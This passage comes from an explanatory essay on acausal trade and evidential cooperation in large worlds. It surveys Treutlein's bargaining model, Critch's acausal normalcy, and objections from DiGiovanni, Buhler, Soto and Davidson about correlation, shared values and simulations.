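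He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get without a deal. He illustrates it with a case derived from Armstrong's work. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility equals the total spent on her goal, while each contribution of y to Bob's goal gives him √(2y). Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85. Multiplying either player's utilities by ten would leave the choice unchanged, so the solution doesn't require comparing Alice's units of utility with Bob's.

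Treutlein chooses the Nash solution mainly because agents who cannot talk need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the others to pick it. The Nash solution is simple, follows from a few plausible axioms and also emerges from some models of haggling. As further evidence, Treutlein reports that Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival. He admits that this may be partly because Nash was famous and published first. The paper count is also weak evidence of what another civilisation would find obvious.

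The mathematics does not single out this compromise either. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a shared set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which any action a player might take has an expected outcome, given that the player takes it, at least as good as that of any alternative. He proves that any plan that leaves every type at least as well off as if each pursued its own goals can be such an equilibrium. Evidential reasoning is therefore consistent with many different compromises, and also with no cooperation at all.

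The Nash solution also needs a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no compromise. In ordinary bargaining, this is the outcome when talks fail, but ECL involves no talks. The obvious candidate is the outcome in which all agents pursue their own goals. Another is the outcome of a game in which each player chooses a threat to strengthen its position. In one of Treutlein's examples, a player who would get 3 if both sides pursued their own goals gets only 2.5 from a compromise based on threats. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter when nobody can make them explicitly, but he leaves the question open.

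Groups of players may also break away. In a three-player example, the Nash solution gives two players 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The first two can get 5 each by cooperating only with one another, because the third gains a lot from the arrangement and contributes little.

Changing the division doesn't always solve this. In another example, the players get 5, 5 and 15 when all pursue their own goals. The first two can get 8 each by working together, which cuts the third to 5. No feasible compromise gives the pair 8 each and the third player its original 15, so either the pair has reason to leave or the third player does worse than with no cooperation. Treutlein proves that when contributions add up, some division is always stable against breakaway groups, provided outsiders may respond by forming compromises that hurt the group. He therefore suggests a lower disagreement point that allows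 for such responses. Under it, an agent may have to accept a compromise that leaves it worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### The assumptions about types

Treutlein presents the model as a way to find open problems rather than as something ready to apply. Like Armstrong, he assumes a finite number of agents, although an infinite universe is the kind most likely to be large enough for ECL. His main results also require that contributions from different universes add up. This excludes agents who care about an average, whom Armstrong thought almost impossible to trade with.

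Treutlein also assumes a common prior, meaning that all players start with the same probabilities for the types and their beliefs differ only because each learns its own type. This lets a player work out how likely its partners think its type is, and so what they would gain from a deal. He calls the assumption unrealistic for humans and says that dropping it could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis".

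The result about large numbers holds only if there are far fewer types than players. With a million players and two types, each type has many members, and what one player does for itself hardly matters. If there are instead a million equally likely types, a player expects only about one other player of any given type. Adding more players doesn't help if the number of types grows with them, because the expected number of other players of a given type, (n − 1) × p(t′ | t), stays about the same. If these types all have different values, Treutlein says, the situation may resemble one with only a few players, where the player's own sacrifice matters again. He doesn't know whether real value systems fall into a small number of clusters or are nearly as numerous as the agents who hold them. In the second case, Armstrong's worry about agents too unusual to trade with would apply to ECL.

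## The dispute since 2023 over how far such cooperation reaches

Armstrong and Treutlein both start from an agent that considers its possible partners and asks what each would give in return. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that this is the wrong place to start. He accepts that civilisations can offer each other something without any contact, but he thinks they would do so mostly by following shared norms, an arrangement he calls acausal normalcy.

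### Norms in place of partners

In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch argues that two agents can agree with less computation by reasoning about each other, because an argument can refer to itself without such a regress. His simplest example is Payor's lemma, a result in provability logic.

To apply it to a prisoner's dilemma, let E be the statement that both agents cooperate, and let □E mean that E is provable. Each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if mutual cooperation is provable, it happens. Cooperation then follows in six steps:

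1. If E is true, then □E → E is true, since anything implies a true statement.
2. A proof of E would therefore yield a proof of □E → E. In symbols, □E → □(□E → E).
3. The agents' rule gives □(□E → E) → E.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □E → E.
5. Steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof of □E → E, which gives □(□E → E).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give E, so both agents cooperate.

Neither agent has to run the other's program, but step 3 works only if each knows that the other follows the rule, and distant strangers don't know this.

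One reviewer of Critch's post agreed that in practice cooperation would depend mostly on abstract reasoning, but called proof search intractable and doubted that these results extend far beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Another proposal in these discussions is a "contract", a computation that every party can run and whose results they all follow. Each party can know the contract perfectly while knowing little about the others, but they would still have to choose the same contract independently.

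Critch also disagrees with the usual account of whom a civilisation should serve. He thinks it should work out what the whole "acausal economy" values and produce that, so that many others reward it at once. It can also help decide what that population tolerates, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. His main candidates for widespread norms concern respect for boundaries such as skin, fences and national borders. One such norm is that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He expects many civilisations to reflect on boundaries, and to foresee that others will too, because boundaries exist whatever anybody thinks of them.

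Critch doesn't present this proposal as a reply to Armstrong, but it would ease some of the obstacles Armstrong describes. An agent wouldn't have to guess what any particular stranger wants, and a norm that stands out could replace some bargaining. Even an agent with very unusual goals could benefit from a norm against interference, though it couldn't expect strangers to advance those goals. The proposal would help agents with directly opposed goals much less, and it doesn't show how many agents would reciprocate.

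One commenter asked why civilisations would adopt norms when they could merge their utility functions and maximise the combined function. Critch replied that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable. It must decide whether to add utilities or multiply them, as the Nash bargaining solution does, and how to treat a partner that exaggerates its preferences to exploit the merger. It must also check that no group of civilisations would do better by joining forces against the merger. He therefore considers rules about boundaries more fundamental than any shared utility function.

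The reviewer mainly doubted the link to human morality, because human ethics probably reflects biases specific to our species and circumstances, while the norms of distant civilisations may depend on facts we don't know. Most of those civilisations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals. The norms might also not protect humans, who may not be advanced enough or may already count as defectors because of how they treat animals. The reviewer found it plausible that boundaries play a key role but saw few compelling mathematical models to support this. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

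Some commentators go further than Critch and argue that everyday trade already contains acausal reasoning. A person uses a vending machine only if she believes it will dispense the goods, and its owner installed it because he predicted people would buy from it. On this view, trade between completely separated parties is an extreme case of something familiar, and rough guesses about other people are enough for acausal reasoning.

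The vending machine example shows that trade can rely on predictions without exact simulations. But the buyer's coin causes the machine to release the goods, and the owner can learn from past sales, so even a causal decision theorist would use the machine. Without these links, trade between distant agents depends on the claim that one's own choice is evidence about a stranger's, which the example does little to support.

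### Correlation with agents who share one's values

Critch's suggestion that agents serve widely held values closely resembles an idea in ECL. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values a little. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of flourishing. If they all switch from simulations to flourishing, each gives up one galaxy of simulations for a million galaxies of flourishing, each worth a thousandth as much to them, so everyone ends up a thousand times better off.

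This gives Armstrong's traders an alternative to looking for green staples. If utility grows in proportion to resources, two traders who serve each other's private goals can at most double what they get. A hundredfold gain would require a product close to ideal for 100 value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist. The gains from a good that everybody already values a little aren't limited in this way.

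On Earth, each owner would prefer everyone else to switch while they kept their own simulations. ECL removes this incentive, since correlated agents would keep theirs too. Forethought expresses the benefit of switching as a ratio:

correlated agents who share the agent's consensus values ÷ correlated agents who share its idiosyncratic values.

The ratio has to exceed the agent's preference for its private goal, which is a thousand to one in this example. The gains also depend on what people want. Many people today seem to spend a roughly fixed share of their money on causes, however much good it does, and people like that wouldn't switch. Agents with no values in common wouldn't switch either.

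Strictly, one should weight each agent in the ratio by how strongly its decision correlates with one's own. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that this correlation is plausibly much stronger among agents who share values. His argument is mainly about humans and early AI systems, but he thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too.

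Suppose that for every correlated agent who shares one's private goal, a million others share only the consensus values, and that one has a thousand-to-one preference for the private goal. If all the correlations are equally strong, the ratio is about a million, and switching to the consensus values brings about a thousandfold gain. If the correlation with the million is a tenth as strong, switching still brings a hundredfold gain. If it is only a ten-thousandth as strong, the million count as 100 agents, the ratio falls to 101, and switching destroys about 90% of the value. DiGiovanni's argument therefore needs a very lopsided correlation to defeat this kind of trade, although trades with smaller gains are easier to defeat.

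This argument also has less force against purely selfish goals. Somebody who cares only about their own consumption shares that goal with no one else, however similar, so they have no distant allies whose sacrifices could offset the gains. The argument matters more for people whose goals concern the whole universe, and ECL's proponents mostly address these people. In *Implications of ECL*, for example, Finnveden assumes that readers care about what happens in places they can never affect.

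### Buhler's case for ignoring ECL in practice

Jim Buhler, who wrote his argument in 2023 and published it later, gives more detailed reasons for expecting such a link. He accepts that in theory everyone should take part in ECL, but denies that it should change which causes people work on. In his example, Alice plans a career in preventing suffering on a vast scale. ECL should change her plans only if she has enough correlated counterparts with other values, can find out what they value and in what proportions, and knows how to act on that information. Buhler concentrates on whether she can find out what they value.

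Buhler argues that accepting a compatible decision theory doesn't make two agents' decisions correlated. They must also process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Agents who match in all these respects probably do so because they share genes, experiences or a design, and these also shape values. He compares them to animals that look and behave alike, which are usually related, though unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features. He asks whether Alice's decision after lunch is more likely to match her own decision before lunch or that of a random cooperator elsewhere in the universe.

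If Alice's counterparts mostly share her origins, their values are not a fair sample of what cooperators in general want. Excluding the ones who agree with her doesn't solve the problem, because the rest also became correlated with her by some narrow route. Working out those routes would take enormously detailed simulations. Buhler concludes that guessing is more likely to make her a "sucker" than a successful trader, and that she should keep pursuing her own goals.

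Buhler adds that these correlations are fragile. A change of mood, or hearing the same fact from a different person, might lead Alice to decide differently. Proponents can again answer that large numbers make up for weak correlations, although *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* grants that we may be able to use only a small fraction of our influence. For simplicity, Buhler treats decisions as either correlated or not, which leaves out the weak correlations this answer depends on.

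However, a large population doesn't resolve his argument about shared origins, because in Treutlein's model a correlation that favours one's own type can remove the gains in a population of any size. A better reply is that the range of possible private goals is vast, so some agents will decide as we do but want different things. Forethought makes this point, but its authors disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are linked, and so about how much ECL offers. None of the parties has measured the link, and they rely on analogies and intuitions about minds that nobody has observed.

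The disagreement has practical consequences. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* that anyone who wants to promote particular values across the universe should care somewhat less about whether those values win out over others. If DiGiovanni and Buhler are right, this argument gives people little reason to change their priorities.

Buhler published his piece with a warning that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views, and he considers DiGiovanni's version of the case better. He has also come to doubt other speculative altruistic projects that rested on seemingly arbitrary guesses, and he looks back with some amusement at how keen he was on them in 2023.

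### Disagreements that no evidence settles

Martín Soto argues that there may be no correct answer about how strongly two agents are correlated, though both sides have so far assumed there is one. In his example, Alice and Bob can read each other's source code, but neither can work out in advance what the other will do. Alice notices similarities between the programs and concludes that if hers cooperates, Bob's probably will too, which is a judgement about a hypothetical case.

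Alice can check ordinary mathematical beliefs against proofs, but she can check a hypothetical only if its condition comes true. Once she defects, she will never learn what would have happened if she had cooperated, because her program was never going to cooperate. Two agents could therefore agree on every mathematical fact they can test and still disagree about such hypotheticals.

Soto describes how this could prevent a deal. Alice considers a commitment that she thinks might encourage cooperation, but she predicts from her rules of thumb that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob, using different rules of thumb, had concluded that he would reciprocate. They fail to cooperate, and because Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested and they could repeat the mistake indefinitely.

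Talking may not help either. If Alice announces that she'll cooperate when Bob says "coconut", Bob learns only that her program produces this sentence. He must still judge what the program would do if he said the word, which is another hypothetical. Occasional random experiments could reveal that cooperation works, but could also disrupt existing cooperation. Soto also suggests that the two could pool their mathematical experience and retrain on it together, so that they share one set of judgements.

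The best reply is that the methods that work well for predicting real mathematics might be similar everywhere, so powerful minds may converge on them and judge hypotheticals in similar ways. Soto is mildly optimistic about this. His intuitive estimate is a 20% chance that superintelligences fail to coordinate because they judge hypotheticals differently, assuming that coordinating is all they want and that they don't race to make commitments first.

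DiGiovanni is less hopeful about a related kind of convergence. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to bargain similarly enough to agree on fair demands. He adds that agents may have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on one another, one of the complications Soto's estimate leaves out.

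### What distant partners can know about each other

A 2026 essay for newcomers uses the term "information-based" trades to try to make the subject less strange. Ordinary traders meet to agree terms and later check that the other side has delivered. Some trades lack one of these steps, and acausal trade lacks both. In the essay's example, a historian learns that a past civilisation gave to charity in return for apples left in certain places. If she thinks its descendants survive and would send $50 to her favourite charity, leaving an apple may be a good bet. On this view, all trade involves uncertainty, and a trader can offer less when the information is weak.

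Readers objected that the historian knows too much. One argued that real acausal traders know nothing about each other beyond what they can deduce from a general model of the universe. Civilisations that care about apples might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities or less. Half of those might want the apples kept away, and none would know that the historian exists. Another reader compared the problem to Pascal's wager, in which many rival gods might reward different acts. A third asked why she should leave the apple, since the descendants will either send the money or not, regardless of what she does. Her choice matters only if their prediction about her depends on it.

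These objections concern the obstacle Armstrong described when he wrote that the other agents exist only in our heads. The objection about opposite wishes is weaker for goals that evolution makes common. If more civilisations want their members to flourish than want them to suffer, promoting flourishing would still help more partners than it harmed. But this defence works only for widely shared goals, so it supports Critch's and Forethought's proposals better than it supports a trade in apples.

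Tom Davidson, in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026), suggests that simulations could provide more detailed information. Civilisations that want to trade would have reason to simulate worlds like ours, just before their inhabitants become able to lock in deals. Such a simulation would show who holds power after artificial general intelligence arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even someone who ran it for entertainment or social science could sell the results to neighbours who want to trade. Davidson therefore concludes that if we are in a simulation, somebody is using it for acausal trade.

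One reader replied that people often produce information useful to others without selling it. Another thought that Davidson's title sounded too confident, because every decision theory has serious problems and so nobody can be sure that acausal trade happens. Davidson answered that he isn't very sure either, but that acausal trade only requires some powerful agents to follow a theory that recommends it. He thinks even causal decision theorists could trade with the help of simulations. An agent that might be in a simulation has a causal reason to cooperate, since whoever is running the simulation may respond to what the agent does.

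The same critic raised a harder problem. There are too many civilisations to simulate, so traders would have to study a sample and treat the rest according to the sample's average. Any one civilisation could then benefit without contributing, and if enough did so, trade might collapse. This is close to Armstrong's point that a utility-dictator whose decision nobody can foresee may rationally defect.

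Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times. A civilisation could then help only the simulated civilisations that it sees helping the ones they simulate. He thinks this arrangement would be stable once in place, but is unsure whether civilisations could reach it.

His count assumes that the simulated civilisations really exist. A simulator can't observe distant civilisations, so it has to choose starting conditions that seem likely. If only one in a thousand of the civilisations it simulates exists anywhere, each real one is simulated about a thousand times on average, and unusual ones perhaps never. This problem would disappear in a universe large enough to contain every possible civilisation, but simulators would still have to sample the right kinds often enough.

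If simulations did work, they could avoid DiGiovanni's objection. One commenter on Critch's post observed that the point of simulating a partner is to create a dependence between two agents whose decisions would otherwise be unrelated. An agent could help those it sees cooperating, whatever they value and however they reason. That would be closer to the trade Armstrong modelled than to ECL. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, tentatively suggests that learning a lot about a partner is good for classic acausal trade and bad for ECL, as in Oesterheld's example of the postal worker.
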